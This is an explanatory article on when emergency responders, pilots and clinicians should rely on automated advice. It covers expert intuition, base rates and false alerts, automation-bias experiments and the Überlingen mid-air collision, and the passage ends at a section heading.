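# When to rely on AI in emergencies: automated advice, training and human judgement

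## What it means to rely on automated advice in an emergency

Decision support systems give a person information, an alert or a recommendation and leave the decision to that person. They are common in emergency work. Airliners carry equipment that detects another aircraft on a collision course and displays an instruction to climb or descend. Hospital software searches patients' records for early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some ambulance services run speech-recognition software on incoming calls to flag a possible cardiac arrest, and people at home type their symptoms into chatbots to find out whether they need to go to hospital. Some of these systems were trained on data, while others, including most cockpit warnings, follow fixed rules that engineers wrote. Much of what researchers know about how people respond to machine advice comes from the older, rule-based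 systems.

Automated advice will sometimes be wrong, so always following it is a bad policy, but so is always going with one's own judgement. The usual goal is *appropriate reliance*, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This is a sensible goal but very little help as an instruction to someone at the scene, who doesn't yet know whether the advice is right. That person has their training, whatever evidence is in front of them, and perhaps a rough idea of how often the system errs.

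### What sets emergencies apart

Someone who relies on automated advice in an emergency may have no time to correct a mistake, whereas an office worker who accepts a bad suggestion from a spelling checker can fix it the next morning. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed experienced fire commanders about unusual and demanding incidents, and found that the commanders had made 78% of their decisions in less than a minute. In 61% of the decisions, lives were under threat or the commander was about to lose control of the fire.

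Information is also incomplete, and it goes out of date while people are still collecting it. *Decision-Making in Emergency Response Organisations* (Kern, Hüttenbrenner and colleagues, 2026) describes how responders to a 2016 explosion at a BASF chemical site in Ludwigshafen, Germany, had to decide on access routes and hazard zones without full information about the processes and substances involved.

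Responders get the least practice with some of the emergencies that matter most, because those emergencies are rare. A paramedic may see chest pain every day but a particular poisoning only once in a career. Many errors are also permanent, and responders can't repeat a collision or a cardiac arrest to try the other choice.

### How trained responders decide

Textbook decision-making means, roughly, listing the options, scoring each one on everything that matters, and picking the best. To find out whether fire commanders do this during a fire, Klein and his colleagues interviewed 26 of them, who had an average of 23 years' experience. They examined 32 incidents in detail and identified 156 points at which the commander could have done something else.

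The commanders described almost no difficult choices, though the researchers had expected them to. The researchers found signs that a commander had compared two options side by side at fewer than 12% of the decision points. At more than 80%, the commander had recognised the situation as a typical one, and the typical response had come to mind with it. From this, Klein and colleagues built the recognition-primed decision model, in which people consider one action at a time instead of comparing options. A familiar pattern suggests an action, and if there is time, the person checks it by imagining it carried out. If it works, they do it. If it has a flaw, they adjust it, or move on to the next action that comes to mind if they can't fix it.

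One rescue shows the whole sequence, and also that recognition quickly produces a workable option but not necessarily the best one. A semi-conscious woman was dangling from the metal supports of a sign on a highway overpass, with two firefighters holding on to her. The commander first pictured his crew attaching the standard rescue harness, but it fastened from the front, she was face down, and turning her would put everyone at risk. He rejected a rescue strap for the same reason, and couldn't think of another way to use it that was simple enough to talk his crew through. Then he remembered the belt that firefighters wear to clip themselves to ladders, which buckles from behind. All this took less than a minute. But the belt was designed for firefighters in heavy coats, and the woman slid out of it and fell into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. Afterwards the commander realised that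 a plain rope would have worked better.

The same skill can also warn an officer that something is wrong. Another officer led his crew into a burning house and aimed water at what looked like the source of the fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the room was very hot and oddly quiet. He couldn't explain this, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire was in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues thought the explanation was more ordinary, that the heat, the noise and the effect of the water didn't fit together as they normally do.

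The study has limits. The commanders were reconstructing their thoughts after the event. They often could not name an alternative, and the interviewers had to suggest one before counting the moment as a decision. The researchers also did not score whether the decisions were correct, so the 80% figure describes how experienced people decide but not how well. Recognition also depends on experience with similar situations, as the exception in the data suggests. When a fire at an oil pumping station burned for most of a week, nobody present had handled anything like it, and more than half of the decisions there came from slower deliberation, mostly in groups.

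An experienced responder usually has a plan in mind before automated advice arrives. Advice that matches the plan adds little, while conflicting advice forces the responder to make a comparison they would normally skip, in the middle of an emergency. Kern and colleagues suspect that fire and rescue commanders have been slow to adopt digital support partly because designers tend to assume that users work through options in order.

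### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Familiar patterns can mislead. In 2013 a fire broke out at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, and the crews attacked it as they would any structure fire. The ammonium nitrate inside detonated and killed several of them. Kern and colleagues contradict themselves on how much the crews knew about the chemical, but in both versions the visible signs pointed to a routine fire.

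*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) gives the best general answer to when a responder should trust their own reading of a scene over a machine's. Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career demonstrating the errors of intuition, wrote it with Gary Klein, who had spent much of his documenting its successes. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition needs a regular environment, in which the available signs reliably go with particular outcomes, and a chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could spot infections before the blood tests came back positive. Stock pickers don't, because their environment isn't regular enough. Firefighters usually meet both, but Kahneman and Klein give the example of a skyscraper fire with unexpected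 damage to the heat shielding of the structural supports, a situation in which no one has had practice.

Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who accurately predicted which patients on the ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

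On this account, people can't judge an intuition by how confident they feel, because a wrong intuition feels the same as a right one. Expertise is also uneven, so a doctor may have excellent instincts for one diagnosis and none for another. It is more sensible to check whether the signs in this kind of case are reliable and whether the person has had the chance to learn them.

Kahneman and Klein cite a pooled analysis of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, in which statistical rules outperformed human judges in 63, did about as well in 65 and did worse in 8. They argue that algorithms do better where the available signs only weakly predict the outcome, because a formula uses those signs consistently and people don't. They say algorithms also do better where the task is so predictable that people err mainly through lapses of attention. But an algorithm needs the right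 variables, a body of similar past cases and stable conditions. An emergency unusual enough to be beyond an expert's experience may well be one for which the software has no similar past cases either.

### Trust and reliance

People often use "trust" and "reliance" as if they meant the same thing. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes them. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output.

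How much people trust automated advice can differ from how much they rely on it. A bystander may follow a chatbot they think little of because they have nothing better, and a pilot may trust a system completely but have no time to switch it on. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a fairly loose link between how much participants said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. If nurses or dispatchers say in a survey that they trust a new tool, their answers are therefore weak evidence of what they will do when it sounds an alarm.

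People can rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when its automated navigation system, an older, rule-based type, malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them.

### Four outcomes and two rates

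If advice is either right or wrong, and a person either follows or rejects it, there are four possible results.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

The table hides something, though. Suppose a dispatcher sends an ambulance after a correct alert. Did the alert change anything, or had the dispatcher decided already? Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by recording a judgement before the advice arrives and another one after it. They then set aside every case in which the person and the system agreed from the start, and calculate two rates from the rest:

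- **Switching to correct advice.** Of the cases in which the person began wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person changed to the right answer.
- **Keeping a correct judgement.** Of the cases in which the person began right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person stood firm.

Ideally, both rates would be 100%. A person who always follows the advice scores 100% on switching and zero on keeping, and a person who never follows it scores the reverse, so neither rate means much on its own.

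Schemmer and colleagues tested this on 200 online workers, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Participants who saw only the advice switched to correct advice 29.59% of the time and kept a correct judgement against wrong advice 71.87% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues take the second figure as a sign that people could tell when the advice was bad. But participants still gave in to wrong advice about 28% of the time, almost as often as they accepted correct advice. This suggests that they mostly stuck with their first answer whatever the AI recommended.

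A second group also saw which words had driven the AI's verdict. Their switching rate was higher, at 38.87%, with no significant loss on the other measure. But explanations take time to read and don't reliably help people catch errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% of the time with one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

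These percentages should not be applied to an ambulance control room. The hotel-review workers earned 12 cents for each correct answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance and found that 20 had used lay people or crowd workers. The concepts apply to emergencies better than the percentages do, but they still need some care, because real emergencies seldom leave a record of what the person thought before the alert appeared. Cases where the person and the AI agree also deserve some suspicion, since *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points to evidence that people look less hard at an AI's reasoning when they like its conclusion.

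### When an alert is worth acting on

A person who can't tell whether a particular alert is true can still ask whether acting on it is a good bet. Let p be the chance that the alert is true, B the benefit of acting on a true alert, and C the cost of acting on a false one, with both measured against doing nothing. Acting gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so on average it pays when pB is greater than (1 − p)C. Rearranged, the rule is to act when

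p > C / (B + C).

If acting on a correct alert does nine times as much good as acting on a false one does harm, the threshold for acting is a 1/(9 + 1), or 10%, chance that the alert is correct, so an alert that is false 85% of the time is still worth acting on. If a drug has dangerous side effects, and treating a healthy patient does four times as much harm as treating a sick one does good, the threshold is 4/(1 + 4), or 80%. The decision to act depends on these benefits and harms as well as on the alert's accuracy, and accuracy is sometimes the less important factor. The alerts that dispatchers in Copenhagen receive for suspected cardiac arrest provide real figures for the same calculation.

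This simple rule is easy to misuse. p is the chance in this case, given everything the person can see, and it may differ a lot from the system's average. If the caller reports that the patient is sitting up and chatting, the chance of a cardiac arrest is close to zero, whatever the software's record. C has to include harm to other people, such as the patient across town who waits longer for an ambulance. Often the person can also check before deciding. This makes sense when the check is quick and B doesn't shrink much in the meantime, but in a cardiac arrest B shrinks by the minute.

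### Why accurate systems give so many false alerts

The chance that an alert is true depends heavily on how common the emergency is. Suppose a hypothetical system detects 90% of real emergencies (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 99% of everything else (its specificity). It is used first on 10,000 calls to a general helpline, of which 10 are real emergencies, and then on 10,000 patients in a high-risk ward, of whom 1,000 are in real danger.

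| | Helpline | High-risk ward |
|---|---|---|
| Real emergencies | 10 | 1,000 |
| True alerts | 9 | 900 |
| False alerts | about 100 | 90 |
| Missed emergencies | 1 | 100 |
| Share of alerts that are true | about 8% | about 91% |

The software is the same in both columns. On the helpline, false alerts outnumber true ones by eleven to one because 1% of a very large number of ordinary calls is far more than 90% of ten real cases. The share of alerts that are real is the *positive predictive value*, which is the figure to use for p when the person has no other information. Cutting the false-alarm rate by a factor of ten would leave about 10 false alerts and 9 true ones, so more than half would still be false.

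A vendor could truthfully advertise the helpline system as 99% accurate, but a system that never raised an alert would be 99.9% accurate on the same calls.

Whether 8% is high enough to act on depends on the break-even rule. If the benefit of acting on a true alert is nine times the harm of acting on a false one, the threshold is 10% and the helpline alert falls just short. If the benefit is nineteen times the harm, the threshold is 5% and the call handler should act, knowing that the alert is probably false. That is hard to ask of anyone, because experience will teach the handler to ignore these alerts, which are false about eleven times out of twelve. This is the practice with feedback that Kahneman and Klein require, but what it teaches may be fatal for a caller whose alert is true.

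### From showing data to acting

So far, "advice" has covered many kinds of automation. Lee and See define automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes, a list that runs roughly from less automation to more. At the low end, a monitor shows a patient's heart rate. At the next level, software interprets the numbers and raises an alert. More automated systems recommend a particular action, or announce what they are about to do and go ahead unless someone vetoes it. The most automated systems act alone. Strictly speaking, decision support goes no further than recommending an action. Acting unless vetoed is a borderline case, because a person can still stop the action if they respond in time.

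The level of automation affects which mistakes are likely. With alerts, the typical danger is an *omission error*, in which the system fails to flag a problem and the person misses it too because they have stopped looking. Recommendations add the risk of a *commission error*, in which someone carries out a wrong instruction despite contradictory evidence. Both can come from *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on automated cues instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Psychologists have tested this tendency with, among other things, a false engine-fire warning in a flight simulator. When a system acts unless a person vetoes it, someone who freezes or is busy with something else relies on it by default.

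Systems low on the scale just supply facts, which take time to interpret. Kern and colleagues warn that large amounts of raw data can add to the mental load of a commander who needed help reading the scene. Systems higher on the scale save that effort, but Kahneman and Klein, who want people to keep supervising algorithms, acknowledge that people grow passive and less watchful once an algorithm is in charge. Some of the saved effort may also have helped people make good decisions. *A Cognitive Engineering Approach to Capture the Context of Decision Making*, which examines police emergency call handling, argues that designers should find out which mental tasks good decisions depend on before they automate any of them. For example, a call handler who types out a caller's account by hand may be working out what is going on as they type.

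## A false engine-fire warning in a flight simulator

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested whether professional pilots would act on a wrong message from a cockpit computer. The pilots were used to "glass" cockpits, in which computer screens replace most of the separate dials. They flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, according to a trade-press account in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). One display showed messages from the engine indication and crew alerting system, an older, rule-based form of automation that monitors the engines and reports faults. During the flight, the system displayed a false warning of an engine fire, and none of the other instruments showed signs of one.

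Before the flight, the researchers reminded the pilots that five other indicators would help them recognise a real engine fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that a message from this system was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Ignorance of the right procedure therefore can't explain why they shut the engine down.

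Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" signs that they would have expected to see but that had never appeared. A pilot could therefore sincerely tell an investigator that the instruments had confirmed the fire. Perhaps these pilots never looked at the instruments and filled the gap in memory later, or perhaps they glanced at them and saw what they expected. Either way, people's accounts of how they made a decision are weak evidence, including the fire commanders' accounts on which Klein and colleagues built their model.

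### Students with and without an automated aid

The engine-fire test could not show how pilots would have done without a warning system, because a false warning can only mislead someone who has one. Missed events allow a fairer comparison, because a gauge can go into the red whether or not a computer monitors it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made that comparison in an experiment published in 1999. Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, the project's final report to NASA.

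Eighty undergraduates flew eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had an automated monitoring aid, which announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers had planned the aid's mistakes, so it was not AI in the modern sense. Of 100 events, it handled 88 correctly, missed six and gave a wrong instruction for six. The researchers warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways, and told them that the gauges and the map were always right.

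| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 events that the aid failed to announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 events on which the aid was wrong | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

(The "about 6" comes from subtracting the two rows above it from the total.)

The students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce (omission errors), while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions (commission errors). Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

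But the students with the aid did better overall, because they gained more from its correct announcements than they lost through its failures. Aviation Today left this result out of its warning about computers in the cockpit. Their total of 88.67 was almost exactly the 88 they would have scored by obeying the aid every time and never looking at a gauge.

### Why people follow a wrong instruction

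Skitka's simplest explanation is that people save effort, since there seems little reason to watch the gauges if the computer is already monitoring them. This is plausible, but the experiment gives it only modest support. Students with the aid found the task as difficult as the others did, said they tried as hard, and were no better at keeping the symbol on its target, so any attention they saved on the gauges didn't visibly improve their flying.

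People may also share responsibility with the aid and make less effort than they would alone, as members of a group tend to do. The students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds.

Another suggestion is that people treat the computer as an authority that knows better than they do. The aid's instructions were right 94% of the time, but the students' average guess was 82%. They mostly followed its wrong instructions even though they underestimated it, which makes the suggestion hard to accept in its simple form. However, students who thought the aid gave more bad instructions made fewer errors, which fits the idea better. Aviation Today adds that a pilot who hasn't been following events closely may doubt himself before he doubts the computer.

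The best-supported explanation is that people look at less evidence. To test it, Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which they heard a bang and smelled smoke in a twin-engine aircraft. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in a series of cases that varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges. They generally sided with the more reliable source, and when the two were equally reliable they showed no significant preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they fail to check the other evidence, rather than because they see it and dismiss it. However, the students were given the contradictory evidence and had no time limit, so the study shows only that people can weigh the two sources sensibly when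 they don't have to look for the evidence themselves.

In two more scenarios, about an overheating car engine and a nuclear reactor, one source indicated that action was needed and the other that nothing was wrong. Students instead tended to favour whichever source indicated a need for action, whether it was the computer or the gauges. In the reactor scenario, this tendency was strongest when a failure to shut down could release radioactivity. The false fire warning had the same imbalance, because only the message indicated that the pilots needed to act. Some of what looks like deference to a computer may therefore be a preference for acting when something might be badly wrong, and the pilot experiment can't separate the two.

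### What training changes

In another experiment, Skitka tried several remedies on 144 students, some working alone and others in pairs. The researchers told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and another group that they had to. For a third group, they also explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students in each group saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

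Only the explanation significantly reduced commission errors. Students who had heard it made an average of 2.59 out of a possible six, compared with 3.31 for those ordered to check and 3.84 for those who merely knew that they could. The on-screen reminder and a second crew member had no measurable effect. Omission errors didn't fall significantly under any of these conditions. People can learn from an explanation how to respond to an instruction, but when the aid misses an event, no instruction appears, and they need to have been watching already.

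Letting trainees see the aid fail can reduce omission errors. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During training, the aid worked perfectly for half of the students and missed two of the ten faults for the other half. In the test, it missed two of 14 faults and misdiagnosed the last one.

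When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 80% of the students who had only heard about failures missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. At the second miss, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had learned from one failure nearly everything that the second had learned in training. People evidently learn this lesson fast, so the purpose of the training is to make sure they learn it before an emergency.

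However, the training did not reduce commission errors. When the aid gave its false diagnosis, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Students who had seen the aid miss faults watched the system more closely while the aid was silent, but they checked its diagnoses no more carefully than before. Bahner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment from their own group that found the opposite. Trainees who had seen the aid give false diagnoses later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did no extra checking while it was silent. Trainees seem to learn to distrust only the function that failed in training, so a training programme has to include both missed alarms and wrong recommendations.

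About a fifth of the students who accepted the false diagnosis had first checked every reading they needed to disprove it. Skitka's explanation that people fail to look therefore covers most commission errors, but not all.

The experiment was small, and the 18% was only two people out of eleven. The test came straight after the training, so the result doesn't show whether the effect would last through the months or years between real emergencies. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Training probably can't prevent it entirely, since substantial numbers of people still made errors after every kind of training described here. But some training clearly reduced particular errors, at least in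 the short term.

### Making people accountable

Mosier and colleagues tested whether pilots would check more if they knew they would have to answer for the result. Imposing this accountability had no significant effect on performance. When the researchers went back through the data, though, they found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other evidence and made fewer errors.

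The researchers found this pattern afterwards rather than creating it, so it doesn't show that feeling accountable makes pilots check. Conscientious pilots may be more likely to do both. If so, telling careless pilots that they are accountable won't make them careful, which fits the failure of imposed accountability.

Alberdi (2009) raises a more basic objection, that terms like "over-reliance" can suggest the wrong cause and so lead to the wrong remedy. Organisations tend to respond with training or new procedures, but these don't address every reason someone might miss a problem that the system also missed. The person may have trusted the system too much, or the problem may have been hard to see. This reference uses "overreliance" only to describe what happened, without implying a cause.

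### Doctors and wrong advice from a language model

The cockpit and life-support experiments used rule-based or scripted aids. A 2025 randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a similar test with ChatGPT-4o, a large language model. It gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate a model's answers critically, and they could choose whether to consult the model's recommendations. Half were offered ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

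Physicians with the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The diagnosis they ranked first was correct 90.5% of the time with good advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. Both groups received good advice on the other three cases, so these averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation on the case it concerns. The age of the model, ChatGPT-4o, hardly matters here, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves and were testing the physicians.

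Qazi and colleagues concluded that the flawed advice had induced automation bias. Their design doesn't quite establish this, because no group worked without AI. Physicians might also have scored about 73% on their own, in which case the flawed advice simply failed to help. The trial also had no untrained group, so it shows that a 20-hour course doesn't make physicians immune, but not whether the training helped. The course may still have taught them to use good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites recent work suggesting that doctors gain more from a language model when they have also had AI training, and using good advice may be easier to learn than spotting bad advice.

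Other research does include the missing comparison. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably in terms of odds), while wrong advice made participants significantly less accurate than they were without advice. The review also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check.

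Experience offers only partial protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with simulated suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, which built up the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

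Results from ordinary clinics are more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA, which assisted consultations with real patients. To check whether doctors were simply adopting the chatbot's assessments, the researchers tried to tell the notes of doctors who had its help from the notes of those who did not, and could do little better than chance. But they had not planted errors in the chatbot's output, so the trial can't show how the doctors would have responded to a mistake it stated confidently.

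### Is it rational to follow an aid that is usually right?

The pilots who acted on the false warning are easy to defend. A real fire could destroy the aircraft, whereas an airliner can normally keep flying with one engine shut down, so by the break-even rule a pilot should act even on a warning that is more likely false than true. The case for acting is stronger still if engine-fire messages are nearly always true. A pilot who always follows such a system will sometimes be wrong, and researchers who stage one of those occasions can make a good policy look bad.

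The student experiment allows a rough test of this defence, because Skitka reported the aid's successes as well as its failures. With the aid, students gave 11.18 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and 6.18 fewer on the 12 it got wrong. If every event matters equally, the students were clearly better off with the aid. They were worse off if a mistake on one of those 12 events does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on one of the other 88 (11.18 divided by 6.18).

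The balance also depends on how often the aid fails. If it had failed on only two events in 100 and the students had behaved the same way, a mistake on those two would have had to be about 12 times as harmful to cancel out the benefit. But people would probably behave differently, since Bahner and colleagues cite several studies in which highly reliable systems led users to check less.

These calculations compare having the aid with not having it. The students could have done better than either obeying the aid blindly or doing without it by checking the gauge after each announcement. A glance would have kept nearly all of the benefit and avoided most of the commission errors. Relying on the aid is easier to defend for omission errors, because catching an event that the aid had failed to announce meant watching the gauges the whole time, which was the work the aid was there to spare them.

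Some evidence also suggests that people in these experiments weren't following a considered policy. The students believed that nearly one instruction in five was wrong and knew that the gauges were always right, so they had a strong reason to check them. The pilots broke a rule that they endorsed on the questionnaire. If they had weighed the risks and chosen to trust the computer, at least some of them would probably have defended that choice afterwards.

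The error rates in these experiments can't be applied to a real cockpit or hospital. The students were working for course credit and the pilots were in no danger. The researchers also chose how often the advice would be wrong, from six instructions in 94 for the students to half of the cases for some of the physicians, and real systems may fail much less often. The experiments also did not account for the seconds a check takes, which can decide the outcome of an emergency. The case for simply following the machine is strongest when a person has no independent information to check it against, or no time to check.

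## The Überlingen collision: when crews are told to obey the machine

Pilots on a collision course at night have seconds to act and can do little to check a machine's advice. On 1 July 2002 a passenger jet and a cargo jet collided near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both had a working collision-avoidance system, but one crew did the opposite of what its system instructed. International rules now require pilots to follow these instructions even when an air traffic controller contradicts them, and Überlingen is the strongest argument for that rule.

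### How TCAS works

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, follows fixed logic and does not learn from data. It needs no equipment on the ground. It sends out a radio signal, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply. TCAS calculates the other aircraft's distance from the time the reply takes, gets its direction from the antenna, and reads its altitude from the reply. Every second, it uses these readings to estimate how long the two aircraft have until their closest approach.

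The most detailed account of both the system and the accident is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau. If two aircraft at cruising altitude are due to pass too close, TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" about 48 seconds before the closest approach. This only warns the pilots to look out and be ready. At about 35 seconds, it issues an instruction such as "climb, climb", officially called a "resolution advisory". If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

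TCAS never tells a crew to turn, because its horizontal data are too noisy, as *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) explains. Its calculations assume that the pilot will react after five seconds and then climb or descend at a set rate, normally 1,500 feet per minute. If the aircraft still aren't separating fast enough, TCAS calls for 2,500 feet per minute.

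### One controller, two screens

Zurich controlled the airspace over Überlingen, and a single controller there was handling all the traffic. His colleague had gone to rest in a lounge out of earshot. This was against the official roster, but managers had tolerated it for years.

Technicians were also working on the computers that night. From 21:13 (UTC, two hours behind local time) the radar ran in a fallback mode, without the visual warning that normally appears when two aircraft get too close. The controller didn't fully know which functions he had lost. From 21:23 the direct telephone lines to neighbouring control centres were off.

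At 21:30 the Tupolev, a Russian passenger jet flying from Moscow to Barcelona, called Zurich at 36,000 feet. The Boeing, a DHL cargo jet bound for Brussels, had just reached the same altitude. They were still about 120 km apart, and a routine instruction would have kept them safely separated. But the controller was busy with a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen, which he had to handle on a different radio frequency and a second screen with a different scale. He also spent time trying to phone Friedrichshafen on a faulty backup line.

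Controllers in Karlsruhe, whose own warning system was working, saw the conflict two minutes before the collision. They tried eleven times to phone Zurich and couldn't get through. An audible alarm went off in the Zurich control room 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody heard it.

### The last fifty seconds

| Seconds left | Controller | Tupolev crew | Boeing crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | | Hear "traffic, traffic" | Hear "traffic, traffic" |
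| 43 | Begins telling the Tupolev to descend | Instructor orders a descent before the message ends | |
| 36 | Finishes the message | Start down as TCAS announces "climb" | Hear "descend" and start down within two seconds |
| 33 | | Copilot points out that TCAS says to climb; instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down | |
| 29 | Repeats the instruction | Acknowledge it and descend faster | |
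| 22 | | | Hear "increase descent" and comply |
| 19 | Reports traffic to the right; it is to the left | Instructor searches the wrong part of the sky | |
| 13 | Misses the Boeing's call because the Airbus is calling too | | Report a "TCAS descent" |
| 8 | | Hear "increase climb"; copilot repeats that it says to climb | |
| 0 | | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on board died: 60 passengers and nine crew on the Tupolev, and the Boeing's two pilots.

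The pilots who shut down a healthy engine in the simulator had followed a false warning. The Tupolev crew made the opposite error, underreliance, by rejecting a correct instruction. They were experienced and had noticed the Boeing on their TCAS display about a minute and a half before they received any instruction. The controller's instruction reached them seven seconds before the one from TCAS, and they were already starting down when they heard "climb". To obey TCAS, they would have had to reverse a manoeuvre as well as choose between conflicting instructions. Only the copilot, who had no official duties on that flight, seems to have understood how much the TCAS instruction mattered, and the controller's second call cut the crew's discussion short.

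The night was clear and the crew had seen the Boeing's lights, but in the dark they had no reference points for judging its height. The navigator thought it would pass beneath them.

The manuals didn't settle the question either. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions and the crew's own lookout as the most important protection against collisions. It called TCAS an additional instrument and described its instructions as recommendations, yet prohibited any manoeuvre against them. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could easily take to mean that the controller came first. The rules of the UN's aviation agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), left pilots free to use their "best judgement". By contrast, the Boeing operator's manual stated that crews should never manoeuvre against a TCAS instruction.

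The crews' training also differed. The Boeing's captain had practised TCAS responses in a simulator the week before. The Tupolev pilots had taken a course and passed a test, but their airline had no simulator with TCAS, and it said they had never received a TCAS instruction in flight.

### When only one crew obeys

| Tupolev | Boeing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs, as TCAS instructs | Descends, as TCAS instructs | Safe separation, according to simulations |
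| Descends, as the controller instructs | Descends, as TCAS instructs | Collision |
| Descends, as the controller instructs | Stays level | No collision, in the BFU's judgement |
| Stays level | Stays level | Only about 50 feet between them in height, so probably a collision |

The controller's instruction, in the third row, came too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart, but the BFU concluded that it would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened. Either source of advice would have worked if both crews had acted on it alone. With no clear rule about which came first, one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS, and both aircraft descended.

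When only one crew obeys TCAS, the danger is that the other will move in the same direction. If the Tupolev had climbed and the Boeing had stayed level, they would probably have missed each other. Even a pilot with a good reason to ignore TCAS takes a risk by doing so, because the other crew may be relying on that pilot to move the opposite way.

TCAS could in principle have prevented the collision by reversing its instructions and telling the Boeing to climb. But the version on board could do this only once the aircraft had swapped positions vertically and were more than 100 feet apart. They were descending at almost the same height, so they never met that condition. Engineers had already developed a change to the logic that, according to later simulations, would have triggered a reversal in time, though the Boeing's crew would still have had to obey it.

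The coordination worked in a more recent encounter. On 10 July 2026, an Iberia Airbus and an Air Europa Boeing 787 were flying towards each other near the Canary Islands, also at 36,000 feet. After TCAS alerts in both cockpits, the Airbus descended 500 feet, the Boeing climbed 400, and both continued safely, according to *TCAS-Alarm über dem Atlantik* (2026).

### The rule that TCAS comes first

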